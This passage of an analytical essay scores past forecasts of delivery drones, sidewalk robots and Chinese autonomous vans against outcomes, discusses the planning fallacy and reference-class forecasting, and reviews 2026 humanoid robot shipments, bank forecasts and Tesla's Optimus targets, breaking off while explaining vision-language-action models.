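The 2016 report hedged its forecast more than the headline number suggests. Joerss and colleagues wrote that the speed of change would depend on wages, regulation and public opinion, and called public opinion one of the hardest things to predict. They also questioned whether regulators and the public would accept 250,000 drones. These caveats got less attention than the number. Cross-Border Magazine's *Drones or delivery bots?* mentioned the effect of labour costs but said that unmanned vehicles would make 80 percent of all deliveries by 2025.

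A defender could also point to a looser sentence in the report, where the consultants see hardly any reason to doubt that the change would "kick in" within ten years. McKinsey's *How customer demands are reshaping last-mile delivery*, a short article on the report, repeats the sentence almost word for word. The prediction came true if it only means that machines would begin to deliver parcels. But according to the chapter title, the vision itself would become reality within ten years, and that vision was of machines delivering 80 percent of parcels.

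A better defence is that McKinsey was right about which machine suits which job. It expected driverless vans to carry far more parcels than drones, and in China they do. It expected drones to work best away from dense cities, for small parcels and fast delivery, which describes Amazon's and Walmart's US services quite well. It was also right to be cautious about sidewalk robots. The report would have been very useful to a carrier deciding in 2016 which machine to test and where.

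Its advice on timing was much worse. Joerss and colleagues warned companies in high-wage countries that they would lose their chance to compete in the last mile if they didn't act soon. The US market changed a great deal, but human drivers did the work. According to Pitney Bowes, Amazon delivered 6.9 billion parcels in 2025 and overtook the US Postal Service as the largest carrier, while volume at UPS fell by 8.7 percent. Smaller carriers more than doubled their volume in a year, mostly by offering lower prices. In 2018 McKinsey had expected established carriers to keep 75 to 80 percent of parcels in 2025. In the US, the Postal Service, UPS and FedEx together had 62 percent, and they lost the rest to companies that also use human drivers.

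## What the delivery forecasts got wrong and right

McKinsey predicted almost exactly how many parcels Americans would receive, but its forecast of how many parcels machines would deliver was off by a factor of about 1,900. Most other delivery forecasts fall between these two in accuracy. The table lists 17 forecasts, targets and deadlines. A dash means that the measure does not apply or its figures are missing.

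| Forecaster | Claim | Due | Slippage | Realised share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Congress, 2012 | Drones fully integrated into US airspace | 2015 | At least 11 years | – |
| Amazon, 2013 | Drone delivery in "four, five years" | 2018 | First delivery 2 years early, routine US service at least 4 years late | – |
| Joerss and colleagues, 2016 | 25 billion US parcels a year | 2026 | – | 97% |
| Joerss and colleagues, 2016 | Machines deliver 80% of parcels | 2026 | 3 months so far | 0.05% at most |
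| Gartner, 2017 | Delivery drones under 1% of the commercial drone market | 2020 | None | Correct |
| Starship, 2019 | 100 university campuses | 2021 | At least 2.5 years | About 50% at most |
| Amazon, 2019 | Drone delivery "within months" | 2019 | 3 years | – |
| Gartner, 2020 | A million retail delivery drones | 2026 | – | Probably under 1% |
| Soper and Day, 2022 | No FAA approval of commercial drone delivery for years | – | Amazon's service began 8 months later | – |
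| Amazon, 2023 | 10,000 drone deliveries in the year | 2023 | – | About 2.5% at the early pace |
| Amazon, 2023 | Drone service in the UK and Italy | 2024 | UK 18 months, Italy at least 20 | – |
| FAA, 2024 | 1.03 million registered commercial drones | 2025 | – | 104% |
| PwC, 2024 | 13 million consumer drone deliveries | 2026 | – | 42% |
| Serve | 2,000 sidewalk robots | 2025 | None | About 100% |
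| Serve, 2025 | Tenfold revenue growth | 2026 | – | About 44% |
| Chinese industry alliance | Nearly 40,000 vans shipped | 2025 | – | 55% |
| Soochow Securities | Over 100,000 vans in service in China | 2026 | – | About 113%, extrapolated |

Five of the 17 forecasts were right or nearly right: McKinsey's of parcel volume, Gartner's from 2017, the FAA's of registrations, Serve's of its fleet and, if growth has continued at its spring pace, Soochow's of the number of vans. In four of these cases, the forecaster started from a large existing number or the company could build the machines itself. Gartner predicted that something small would stay small. When a forecast started near zero and depended on other people's choices, the actual figure was never much more than half the predicted one.

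### First deliveries and volumes

Launches slipped by between 18 months and about five years, and Amazon's first delivery came early. Volumes missed by factors, which are hard to compare with years. One way is to ask how long the actual number would need to catch up with the forecast if it doubled every year from now on:

years to catch up = log₂(forecast ÷ actual)

If volumes doubled every year, McKinsey's 80 percent would be reached in about 11 years, Gartner's million drones in nearly eight (assuming that 5,000 exist today), and PwC's forecast for 2026 in about 15 months. So the boldest volume forecasts slipped far more than the launches did, while a volume forecast made two years ahead slipped about as much as a launch. Doubling may be too slow an assumption, since consumer drone deliveries rose about fivefold in 2026. But even at that rate, which no delivery machine has kept up for long,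 McKinsey's number is almost five years away.

Press coverage often mixed first deliveries with forecasts of large-scale use. MediaPost's *526,000 Drones To Ship Next Year* reported both Gartner's forecast of 122,000 retail drones in 2023 and the first paid drone delivery by the pharmacy chain CVS.

### Companies and outside analysts

Companies did at least as well as outside analysts, and the two largest misses came from McKinsey and Gartner. The comparison is not quite fair, because companies mostly set targets one or two years ahead for things they partly controlled, while the consultancies forecast whole markets six to ten years ahead.

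Outside analysts and the industry rarely made forecasts of the same quantity. For the number of autonomous delivery vans in China at the end of 2026, the forecast from the outside broker Soochow looks much closer than that of the industry's own alliance, which expected 150,000. Stock analysts' revenue forecast for Serve matched the company's guidance and was just as wrong. An outside forecast adds little if the analyst got the numbers from the company.

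### Four explanations

The usual explanations for the missed forecasts are immature technology, regulation, cost and weak demand. Each was an obstacle somewhere, so examples of any of them are easy to find. A better test is whether the machines spread in places where one of these obstacles was missing.

| Case | Machine works | Legal | Cheaper than the alternative | Handover suits customers | Result |
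|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon's drones to 2022 | No | No | Unknown | Unknown | A small trial, then a late launch |
| Manna's drones in Ireland | Yes | Yes | Not shown | Yes | About 200,000 deliveries in five years |
| Serve's robots in 2026 | With remote help | Yes | No | Mostly | Fewer than 800 robots active a day |
| Parcel lockers in Germany | Yes | Yes | Yes | Often not | Door delivery still dominates |
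| Starship's grocery robots in Finland | Yes | Yes | Yes, by Starship's account | Yes | About one in five grocery deliveries |
| Chinese vans from depot to station | Yes | In many cities | Yes | Staff unload | 47,000 vans in early 2026 |

Regulation is the weakest explanation of small shares in this test. Gartner treated it as the main barrier. The logistics company AsstrA (2020) reported that Gartner's experts expected the regulatory barriers to be largely gone by 2025, which would allow full-scale operations. Regulators lifted the most important one for Wing, Zipline and Amazon in 2023 and 2024, and their deliveries grew quickly afterwards. But the world's fleet is still at most 3 percent of what Gartner forecast. In Ireland, Manna had permission from the start and stayed small.

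People ordered about as many parcels as McKinsey expected, so weak demand for delivery explains little. They did not dislike drones either. PwC reports that 40 percent of residents in one Dublin suburb had ordered from Manna. But customers may like fast delivery and still not want to do part of the courier's job, as the German lockers suggest. McKinsey found it encouraging that 60 percent of consumers favoured drone delivery or were at least indifferent to it, but indifferent people will not walk to a van in the rain unless it saves them money.

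Immature technology explains most of Amazon's delay up to 2022. It cannot explain the lockers, and it is a poor explanation for Manna's small numbers, because Manna's drones were already delivering meals every day.

Cost is the explanation that fits these cases best. It was a problem for Serve and probably for Manna, but not in China or, if Starship is right, in Finland. The only exception is lockers, which were cheap and still failed to take over. But high cost is partly a result of immature technology. Serve pays remote workers because its software cannot handle every crossing, so better software would lower its cost per delivery. A forecaster who asks only whether the robots work will miss this, because they do work with remote help.

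Machines took over a large amount of work only in the two cases that faced none of the obstacles in the table. This is weak evidence, because the six cases were picked after the results were known and the Finnish one depends on a company's claims about itself.

### Why likely steps make an unlikely forecast

McKinsey's van forecast was unlikely to come true because it needed five conditions to hold together, even though each was likely on its own. The same arithmetic shows why first deliveries tend to come before large volumes, which need more conditions to hold.

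Suppose that each condition has an 80 percent chance of being met within ten years, that an unmet condition is equally likely to be met in any year, and that the conditions are independent. The chance that all *n* of them hold after *t* years is then:

(1 − 0.2^(*t*/10))ⁿ

| Conditions | Chance that all hold within ten years | Years until the chance reaches 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 4.3 |
| 2 | 64% | 7.6 |
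| 3 | 51% | 9.8 |
| 5 | 33% | 12.7 |
| 8 | 17% | 15.5 |

A first customer delivery may depend on only two conditions: a drone that can make the trip and a regulator who allows it on one route. "Within ten years" is a fairly safe forecast for that. Reaching a material share of deliveries also requires low costs, enough drones per supervisor, factories, sites and willing customers. With seven or eight conditions, a forecaster who is just as optimistic about each one should expect to wait about 15 years. The same optimism can therefore produce a forecast that is right about the first delivery but years off about volume.

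As with McKinsey's vans, the conditions are not really independent. If they were always met or missed together, the chance of meeting all five would be 80 percent instead of 33, and the true chance is somewhere between.

Forecasters rarely do this calculation, and they often treat a condition as certain, as McKinsey did with regulation. Treating one of the five conditions as certain raises the estimated chance from 33 to 41 percent. That error is modest, but McKinsey's forecast also more or less took the supervision ratio and customers' cooperation for granted.

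### The planning fallacy

The planning fallacy is the habit of underestimating how long one's own plans will take. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky studied it in the 1970s. Kahneman and Dan Lovallo later argued that it comes from taking an "inside view", in which planners think through the steps of their project. Planners who take an "outside view" ignore the steps and look at how similar projects turned out.

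*From Nobel Prize to project management* (Flyvbjerg, 2006) retells an example from Kahneman's own experience. Kahneman was on a team writing a school curriculum in Israel, and its members estimated that they would need 18 to 30 months. When asked how long comparable teams had taken, the team's curriculum expert said that about 40 percent had never finished and the others had taken seven to ten years. He already knew this when he made his own optimistic estimate minutes earlier. The team carried on anyway and finished eight years later, but schools rarely used the curriculum.

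Another example comes from an essay on Read the Sequences, a website about rationality. Japanese students expected to finish their essays ten days before the deadline but finished one day before it. They told researchers that they usually finished such work one day before the deadline.

Reference-class forecasting, Flyvbjerg's method for using the outside view, has three steps. The forecaster finds a group of similar past projects, works out how their results were distributed, and places the new project in that distribution. In his transport data, railways cost on average 45 percent more than planned, and passenger numbers were 51 percent below forecast.

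The median of the 11 numerical realised shares in the first table is about 50 percent. By this measure, the typical delivery forecast was no worse than the typical forecast for a railway, a technology nearly two centuries old. The worst delivery forecasts were much further off. A railway that attracts half the expected passengers still runs trains, but McKinsey was forecasting the use of a vehicle that nobody was selling, so its forecast could be wrong by almost any amount.

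Flyvbjerg doubts that bad data cause such errors. If they did, the errors should scatter evenly around zero and shrink as the data improve, and in transport they do neither. The delivery errors are also mostly in one direction. Flyvbjerg's alternative explanations are optimism bias, in which forecasters fool themselves, and strategic misrepresentation, in which they deliberately exaggerate to win approval or money. Amazon's 2019 promise does not clearly fit either, because the executive who announced it may have believed a date that his employees knew was unrealistic.

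The outside view is also difficult to apply because someone has to choose the reference class, which Flyvbjerg concedes is harder for new and unfamiliar technologies. In *Reference class forecasting*, Cantarelli, Davis and colleagues note that questions remain about the method's validity and limits even as more governments and companies adopt it. The FAA's Part 108 proposal is a small example of the problem, since a forecast based on the agency's two earlier delays was only a little better than the deadline itself.

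The essay on Read the Sequences reports that experienced outsiders are often more accurate than a project's planners, despite knowing fewer details, because they remember similar projects. McKinsey and Gartner were outsiders, but they reasoned like planners, working forward from what the machine would cost and what it could do.

### How other technology forecasts did

Studies that check past technology forecasts disagree widely about how accurate they were. Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013), in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, found that only the forecasting method and the time horizon made a significant difference to accuracy. About 38 percent of the forecasts they studied that looked up to ten years ahead succeeded, compared with 14 percent of those that looked further. Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies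 for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, rated 81 forecasts from the 1990s as 76 percent accurate on average.

Much of the gap comes from different definitions of success. Kott and Perconti accepted a forecast if, anywhere in the world, the system had passed its tests, was on sale, or was in use, even experimentally. They deliberately did not measure adoption, because it depends on markets and politics as well as technology. By their standard, Bezos's forecast came true in 2016, and sidewalk robots and driverless vans are successes too. Fye and colleagues required the event to happen within 30 percent of the forecast period before or after the forecast date. Under that rule, McKinsey's ten-year forecast would have until September 2029 to come true, which would require machine deliveries to grow about 16-fold every year.

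Even by Kott and Perconti's generous standard, forecasts about weapons, vehicles and other physical systems scored 0.65, while those about sensing, computing and communication scored 0.87. Albright checked forecasts for the year 2000 and found a similar difference.

In *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*, Mullins (2018) applied the 30 percent rule to 435 forecasts made ten or more years ahead, and 37 percent of those about technology succeeded. Five of the 17 delivery forecasts succeeded, or 29 percent, which is not very different given the small number and the looser scoring. Mullins also found that forecasts were as likely to be too late as too early. This seems to contradict the planning fallacy, but the comparison presumably excluded forecasts that never came true, since their lateness couldn't be measured. The forecasts in the study also came mostly from governments and international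 bodies, which had less commercial reason to be optimistic than Amazon or PwC.

In Mullins's data, forecasts that extended a measured trend succeeded 48 percent of the time, and those based on expert opinion succeeded 16 percent of the time. All 61 expert forecasts came from a single document, a 1964 study by the think tank RAND, so this is weaker evidence about experts than it seems. Still, the delivery record fits the same pattern, since the FAA and Soochow extended counts of real machines and their forecasts did well.

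Forecasters also tend to be too sure of themselves. Kahn and Wiener, whose 100 forecasts Albright scored, wrote in 1967 that they would probably agree with 90 to 95 percent of the estimates that these innovations were very likely by 2000. In *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”*, Muehlhauser (2016) points out that about 45 percent came true and concludes that the two were hugely overconfident, though he grants that their wording leaves some doubt about what they meant. Nobody can check the delivery forecasts this way because the forecasters gave no probabilities, and "could" might have meant 10 percent or 90 percent.

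### Rodney Brooks's scorecard

Most of the dated predictions Brooks published in 2018 take the form "no earlier than" a certain year. In his latest update, from the summer of 2026, he settled seven of them early. The one about delivery was that no robot in service before 2028 would be able to carry a package from a vehicle into a house and put it down inside the front door. He now considers that prediction safe because he has not seen even a plausible demonstration. By his count, food delivery robots still need at least three people for every delivery: one to load the robot, the customer to unload it, and a remote operator who can take over.

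Brooks has done much better than the executives he was arguing against. In his January scorecard, he revisited a 2017 collection of 20 predictions about self-driving cars. Eighteen had reached their deadlines, and none of those had come true.

A "no earlier than" prediction, however, is wrong only if the event happens before the date given. If the first robot puts a parcel in a hallway in 2060, Brooks's 2028 will still count as accurate. His score therefore shows that he was seldom too pessimistic, but not that he knew when things would happen. He has had more trouble predicting the latest date by which something would happen. He expected space tourists to be making suborbital flights more than once a week by 2026, but both companies in that business have paused. He also expected a major city to ban human drivers from a sizeable area by 2031, and now describes that prediction as in grave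 danger. He says he was a little too optimistic overall. In its 2018 revision, McKinsey was more cautious than Brooks about robots at the front door, expecting them only after 2030.

Brooks was most clearly too cautious about robotaxis. He predicted that no driverless taxi would pick up and drop off passengers at places of their choice in a major US city before 2032. He concedes that Waymo, another sister company of Google, had a service in San Francisco that looks and feels like this eight years early. He does not mark his prediction as a miss, because remote workers advise the cars and he had meant taxis that need no such help. That is a fair point about the technology and the cost, but Starship's and Serve's robots count as routine service despite their remote workers. By the same standard Waymo's taxis do too, so Brooks was about eight years too cautious. *Behavioral Safety Assessment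 towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (Liu, Boyd and colleagues, 2026) reports that Waymo was open to the public in ten US cities by early 2026.

Brooks has a commercial interest as well. His company, Robust AI, sells warehouse robots that work without remote operators, and in the same update he contrasts them with Waymo's cars.

### Famous failures and incentives

The 17 forecasts are not a random sample, because journalists repeat bold numbers and have much less reason to return to a cautious forecast such as Gartner's from 2017. Repetition also removes hedges. InternetRetailing's *US and German parcel delivery markets expected to double by 2025* (2016) reported that McKinsey expected machines to deliver 80 percent of parcels in ten years, and said that the parcel markets were "set to double", where Joerss and colleagues had written only that they could.

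Leaving out the best-known failures, McKinsey's forecast of 80 percent and Gartner's of a million drones, raises the median realised share only from about 50 to 55 percent. These forecasts therefore barely affect the size of the typical miss, though they are the source of the impression that forecasters were wrong by factors of hundreds.

Promoters gain from optimism even when they turn out to be wrong. McKinsey, Gartner and PwC, which all sell advice to the companies they were addressing, accompanied their forecasts with advice to act soon. AsstrA relays Gartner's view that companies would have to start investing at once to reach the forecast for 2026, and a partner quoted in PwC's report calls early adoption advantageous. A consultancy would have had little to sell retailers if it had told them in 2016 to wait ten years, although that advice would have been right about drones.

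Sceptical forecasts have also failed. Wise (1976), in *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940*, found that predictions of no change were no more accurate than predictions of change, and that expertise helped very little. In delivery, the FAA's 2014 forecast of 7,500 drones was far too low, Soper and Day were wrong within months, and McKinsey mistakenly expected cheap labour to keep machines out of countries like China. Predictions that drone delivery would never happen have already proved wrong. Amazon is expanding its drone deliveries, and Betz (2026), in *Amazon plans massive expansion of Prime Air drone deliveries*, lists Walmart, DoorDash and Uber as doing the same.

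Amazon may meet one part of its largest promise early. In 2022 it wanted to offer drone delivery to tens of millions of customers by the end of the decade, and Greenawalt writes that the service will reach communities with that many customers by the end of 2026. Living in one of those communities doesn't guarantee an eligible address, though, and the current service is fairly concentrated. Sleightholm (2026), in *Amazon Plans Major Expansion of Prime Air Drone Delivery in 2026*, counts 11 sites in 10 metropolitan areas, so the 80 or so cities and towns they serve are mostly neighbours. Amazon is still 99.8 percent short of the other part of the promise, 500 million packages a year.

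The table leaves out some of the largest errors, which were developments that nobody forecast. Kott and Perconti call this omission a serious gap in studies like theirs, which check whether predicted technologies appeared but not whether anyone predicted the ones that did. For example, none of the table's forecasts from 2013 to 2018 mentions China's depot-to-station vans, the biggest success in delivery automation so far.

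## Forecasts for humanoid robots and their record so far

Makers of humanoid robots, most of them Chinese, are shipping several times as many as a year ago and have beaten some analysts' forecasts. But most of these robots perform for audiences, gather data or go to research laboratories, while the largest forecasts depend on robots doing paid work in factories, warehouses and homes.

### Shipments in 2025 and 2026

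Nobody knows exactly how many humanoid robots manufacturers ship. For 2025, the Shanghai Municipal Government's *AgiBot gains lead in world humanoid robot uptrend* (2026) gives the research firm Omdia's estimate of 13,000 worldwide, while Bank of America Institute uses 20,000.

The counts for the first half of 2026 are further apart. TechNode's *Chinese Makers Accounted for More Than 97% of Global Humanoid Robot Shipments* (2026) reports a count of 19,100 by the research firm Smart Analytics Global. Counterpoint Research (2026) counted just over 22,000, and Gasgoo's *IDC* (2026) gives nearly 25,000 from the research firm IDC. One Chinese industry body put Chinese makers' shipments above 30,000, according to ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026), and the head of another gave a figure of more than 40,000, according to 廖's *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000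 in H1 amid factory push* (2026).

The counts may use different definitions of "humanoid". AgiBot, the largest maker, sells half-size and wheeled models as well as full-size ones, and some counts may leave out two-armed robots on wheeled bases. China's share also seems to be measured differently. IDC's 78 percent appears to be the share of robots that went to Chinese buyers, while the 97 percent in TechNode's headline is the share that Chinese companies made.

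AgiBot and its rival Unitree ship about three quarters of the world's humanoids, so their recent results give a rough idea of the full year. Global Times' *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth* (2026) reports that AgiBot had built 20,000 robots in total by September. AgiBot shipped about 5,100 in 2025 and 9,700 in the first half of 2026, which leaves at most 5,200 for the third quarter, only slightly above its quarterly average for the first half. Unitree's third-quarter revenue was about 15 percent above its average for the first two quarters. Both companies are still growing, but neither result suggests a second half several times larger than the first. Counterpoint's forecast of just over 50,000 for 2026 therefore looks about right by its own way of counting.

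### Bank forecasts

In *Humanoid Robots*, analysts at the US bank Goldman Sachs first considered a market of $6 billion achievable in 10 to 15 years. In January 2024, Du and Isayama's *Humanoid Robot* quadrupled the bank's forecast for shipments in 2035 to 1.4 million. *The global market for humanoid robots could reach $38 billion by 2035* (Goldman Sachs, 2024) adds a forecast of more than 250,000 robots shipped in 2030, almost all for industrial use.

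The increase was mainly due to progress in AI and a 40 percent fall in manufacturing costs, which the bank had expected to fall by 15 to 20 percent a year. Du and Isayama thought most of the hardware was ready, but they still questioned whether a general-purpose robot was possible. If technical or manufacturing problems persisted, they expected volume production of advanced models to be delayed by two years. In their optimistic case, shipments would reach a million in 2031.

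Goldman Sachs raised its forecasts again in August 2026, as 龙 reported in *高盛将人形机器人市场规模预测上调4倍，电商仓库和汽车生产线最快应用*. Morgan Stanley has revised its forecast for China even more often. The Next Web (2026) reports that the bank began the year with a forecast of 14,000 robots for 2026, doubled it in January and nearly doubled it again in June. This forecast counts only robots that makers sell to others.

The table scores each forecast on the assumption that makers ship 50,000 humanoids in 2026, nearly all of them Chinese.

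| Forecaster | 2026 | Realised share in 2026 | 2030 | 2035 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goldman Sachs, before August 2026 | 51,000 | 98% | 256,000 | 1.4 million |
| Goldman Sachs, August 2026 | 75,000 | 67% | 890,000 | 6.5 million |
| Morgan Stanley, start of 2026, China | 14,000 | About 350% | 262,000 | – |
| Morgan Stanley, January 2026, China | 28,000 | About 170% | 262,000 | – |
| Morgan Stanley, June 2026, China | 50,000 | About 97% | 446,000 | – |
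| Bank of America, early 2026 | 90,000 | 56% | 1.2 million | 10 million |

Bank of America's figure for 2030 comes from Fortune (2026). If Goldman's August revision proves too high, Goldman will have replaced a nearly perfect forecast with a worse one. But how accurate the forecasts look depends heavily on whose shipment count is used. If China really shipped 40,000 humanoid robots in six months and keeps up that pace, Goldman's 75,000 is slightly too low and Bank of America's 90,000 is close.

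Chinese production has beaten several forecasts. By every count, makers passed Morgan Stanley's first forecast for all of 2026 within six months. The research firm TrendForce expected China's output to grow 94 percent this year, according to I-Connect007's *China’s Humanoid Robot Output to Up 94% in 2026*, but Counterpoint found that worldwide shipments rose nearly 300 percent in the first half. In 2023, China's industry ministry called for mass production by 2025. AgiBot and Unitree each shipped more than 5,000 humanoids in 2025, according to CGTN (2026), which meets that target on any ordinary reading of "mass production".

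The forecasts for later years are much harder to reconcile. Shipments would have to double every year from 50,000 in 2026 to reach Goldman's forecast of 890,000 in 2030, or grow by about 79 percent a year to reach the 510,000 that IDC's *From Task Execution to Value Creation* (2026) forecasts. For 2035, Interact Analysis' *Humanoid Robot Revenue to Reach $15bn by 2035* (2026) forecasts just over 700,000, and Bank of America expects 14 times as many.

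Morgan Stanley's *Could AI Robots Help Fill the Labor Gap?* forecasts 8 million working humanoids in the United States by 2040, and its *Humanoids* suggests the world could have more than a billion by 2050. If about 70,000 exist at the end of 2026, the stock would have to grow by 49 percent a year for 24 years to reach a billion. The bank expects adoption to stay fairly slow until the mid-2030s, so its forecasts will be hard to test for a decade.

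Goldman has raised its volume forecasts without bringing its dates forward. In 2024, Du and Isayama thought factory robots could pay for themselves sometime between 2024 and 2027. A machine-written summary of a newer Goldman report, 金融界's *高盛预计具身智能2030至2035年迎大规模商业化拐点，2035年全球出货量近648万台* (2026), puts industrial and commercial trials in 2027 to 2029 and large-scale use only in 2030 to 2035. The two statements are compatible, since a robot can pay for itself in one factory while the rest of the industry is still running trials, but the later one is more cautious about timing.

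### Tesla's targets

Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, has given dates for the company's Optimus robot since 2021. The more specific ones began in 2024.

| Date of statement | Target | Result |
|---|---|---|
| April 2024 | Possible sales to other companies by the end of 2025 | Missed. Now planned for around the end of 2027 |
| July 2024 | Low production for Tesla's own use in 2025, and "hopefully" high production for other companies in 2026 | Some production in 2025, no high production in 2026 |
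| January 2025 | A plan for about 10,000 robots in 2025, with several thousand more likely | Fewer than 800 |
| October 2026 | Deliveries to other companies around the end of 2027 | Open |

Robotics and Automation News (2026) reports that Tesla had nearly 5 percent of 2025 installations by Counterpoint's count, and Counterpoint's total for the year was about 16,000. Tesla therefore installed at most about 800 robots, which is 8 percent of the plan, or 27 percent if "several thousand" meant only 3,000.

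Between April 2024 and October 2026, the forecast date for outside deliveries slipped by two years, so the expected wait shortened only from about 20 months to 14 over those 30 months.

Tesla has started production on a line in Fremont, California, that it designed for a million robots a year. *Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem* (Lambert, 2026) reports that Musk expects to need at least a year to reach that rate, about 20,000 a week, because parts of the design are still changing. *Tesla Targets 1,000 Optimus Robots Produced Weekly In Rapid Production Ramp-Up* (Schurman, 2026) describes a smaller target of 1,000 a week.

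Tesla's quarterly update was less specific. According to EconoTimes' *Tesla Starts Optimus Production Without Giving an Output Target* (2026), the company labelled the Fremont line "Early Ramp" and gave no production target. In December, Musk forecast a useful Optimus at scale in the fourth quarter of 2027, but he didn't say how many robots that meant (Hale, *Musk Says Optimus Will Be Built at Scale by Late 2027*, 2026). A forecast of production "at scale" is hard to score because a thousand robots a week and a million a year could both qualify.

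### Other makers' targets

Other US companies announced large factories early. Agility Robotics said in 2023 that its Oregon plant would be able to build more than 10,000 Digit robots a year. In 2025 Figure, a Californian start-up, announced a production line for up to 12,000 robots a year and spoke of 100,000 over four years.

These statements were mostly about capacity, and a company can own a large factory with few orders. If Chinese companies made 97 percent of the 19,100 humanoids that Smart Analytics Global counted in the first half of 2026, all other makers together shipped fewer than 600. That count may omit robots that companies build for their own use, but Western makers as a group are far below the output they said they could reach.

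Chinese makers have set ambitious targets too. UBTECH, which sells mainly to factories, raised its 2026 target for the Walker S series from 2,000–3,000 robots to 5,000. Counterpoint attributes 4.4 percent of first-half shipments to UBTECH, or just under 1,000 humanoids, so the company would need to ship about four times as many in the second half to meet the target. AgiBot is aiming for revenue of more than 10 billion yuan by 2027. It took in close to 2 billion in the first half of 2026, nearly twice as much as in all of 2025.

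### What buyers do with the robots

In Counterpoint's breakdown, more than 60 percent of the humanoids shipped in the first half of 2026 went to entertainment, performances, research or data production. Service and guidance, which includes greeting visitors and working in unstaffed pharmacies, accounted for about 19 percent. Manufacturing accounted for 13 percent, or about 2,900 robots, and logistics for 5 percent, or about 1,100.

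TechRepublic's *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge 272% as Chinese Vendors Capture 97% Share* seems to contradict this, citing Smart Analytics Global's finding that more than 70 percent of shipments went to "industrial and commercial" uses, up from about 50 percent a year earlier. The two firms probably sort the same robots differently, since companies that rent out dancing robots or sell training data are also commercial customers. Counterpoint's narrower categories are more useful for judging how much human work the robots have taken over.

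Even among the roughly 4,000 robots in manufacturing and logistics, some are not doing regular work. 廖 describes Chinese makers putting robots on trial factory lines, and Interact Analysis reported in May that companies were not yet using humanoids as workers at scale. By comparison, Amazon alone has more than a million robots at its sites, nearly all built for one kind of task, according to 龙.

卜 reports in *行业跨入“早期商业化”阶段！大摩大幅上调中国人形机器人出货预测* that Morgan Stanley estimates half-size models such as Unitree's G1 will make up about 70 percent of China's humanoid shipments in 2026. Buyers use them mostly for entertainment, data collection, government projects and interactive services. The bank expects full-size robots to reach about half of shipments in 2027 and 70 percent in 2028.

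China's State Grid ordered 8,500 robots for 6.8 billion yuan, but only 500 of them are humanoids. Another 3,000 have two arms without a full humanoid body, and 5,000 have four legs. The carriers SF Express and China Post have begun using humanoids made by Robotera in their logistics centres.

Counterpoint expected cumulative installations of humanoid robots to exceed 100,000 by 2027, with logistics, manufacturing and the car industry taking about 72 percent of that year's robots. The total will probably be reached, since about 70,000 robots should exist by the end of 2026. But manufacturing and logistics took only 18 percent in the first half of 2026, so their share would have to quadruple to match the forecast. The 2027 figures will soon show whether the robots are moving into these industries.

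### Speed, errors and remote operators

Humanoid robot makers publish many videos but few records of work. Figure published one of the more detailed records in November 2025, after its robots had spent most of a year at a BMW plant in South Carolina. The robots took sheet-metal parts from a rack and placed them in a welding fixture, three parts per car. Figure reported that they loaded more than 90,000 parts in about 1,250 hours.

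The robots averaged 72 parts an hour over 1,250 hours of operation. The required cycle was 84 seconds for three parts, or about 129 parts an hour, so they worked at 56 percent of the required rate. Stoppages and waiting for the line could both explain the difference. At ten hours a shift, 1,250 hours is 125 shifts, or about six months of weekday work for one robot.

Figure's target was for the robots to place more than 99 percent of parts correctly per shift with no human intervention. At 720 parts a shift, a robot that barely met the accuracy target would still misplace seven. The robots did real factory work, which is better evidence than a staged demonstration, but they did only one task at one station. A published log of interventions would be more informative than a target of zero.

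Agility reported in the same month that its Digit robots had moved more than 100,000 plastic containers at a warehouse in Georgia run by the logistics company GXO. Commercial service there had started in mid-2024, so the site averaged about 200 containers a day. Digit was doing paid work over a long period, but in small amounts.

UBTECH told the Financial Times in early 2026 that its Walker S2 was 30 to 50 percent as productive as a human worker, and only in certain tasks, such as stacking boxes. Du and Isayama had assumed that a robot would be twice as productive as a person when they calculated in 2024 how soon robots would pay for themselves.

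A simple calculation shows how much this matters to a buyer:

payback in months = price ÷ (worker's monthly cost × robot's relative output × shifts per day)

Suppose a robot costs 100,000 yuan and a worker costs 6,000 yuan a month, the wage that iResearch used for van drivers.

| Robot's output per shift | Payback with one shift a day | Payback with two shifts |
|---|---|---|
| 30% of a worker's | 56 months | 28 months |
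| 50% | 33 months | 17 months |
| 100% | 17 months | 8 months |
| 200% | 8 months | 4 months |

Energy, repairs and remote help would lengthen all of these payback periods. 财联社's *摩根士丹利发布最新人形机器人调查* (2026) describes a Morgan Stanley survey of 94 executives in China, in which companies wanted their money back in 26 months on average. A robot with half a worker's output could meet that target by working two shifts, if it lasted long enough. Durability is still a problem for Tesla. According to Lambert, Musk said the company has to make sure that Optimus does not wear out after a month of use. He called the hand the main difficulty, because the fingers must be soft enough for delicate objects and still survive constant wear.

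The price in this example is also optimistic. In the survey, 72 percent of executives considered a humanoid economically viable only below 100,000 yuan, up from 53 percent a year earlier. Bank of America estimated that the parts alone for a Chinese-made humanoid cost $35,000 (about 230,000 yuan) in 2025, and expects that to fall below $17,000 by 2030. Even then, the parts could cost slightly more than most of these executives would pay for the whole robot. Small models already sell for less, but they cannot do most factory work.

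Makers of home robots still plan to use remote operators. When 1X opened orders for NEO, its $20,000 household robot, in October 2025, it offered customers a mode in which an employee would control the robot for chores it had not learned. The employee would see into the customer's home through the robot's cameras.

Staged performances reveal little about any of this. After humanoids danced and fought on China's Spring Festival television gala in February 2026, Goldman's analysts praised the hardware but found the show too choreographed for them to judge the AI, according to Deep News' *Goldman Sachs on "Spring Festival Gala Robots"*. Musk has made the same criticism of competitors' demonstrations and promised a video of Optimus doing tasks nobody had programmed in advance.

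### How robots learn from images and instructions

The main reason to expect faster progress is that engineers have changed how they program robots. Under the older method, they wrote rules for each task, such as where to move the arm and how hard to close the gripper. A rule that worked for one box could fail when somebody turned the box around.

Many developers now train vision-language-action models, large neural networks that turn camera images and a written instruction, such as "put the cup in the sink", into movements. The software converts the image and the words into tokens, the units that a language model processes. The model then produces tokens that represent small movements of the arm and fingers. The motors carry these out, the cameras take a new image, and the cycle repeats, usually several times a second.

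Developers normally start with a model that has already learned from text and images on the internet, so it can recognise a cup. They then train it on recordings of robots doing tasks, often with a person controlling the robot. In the simplest version, training adjusts the model to make the recorded movements as probable as possible:

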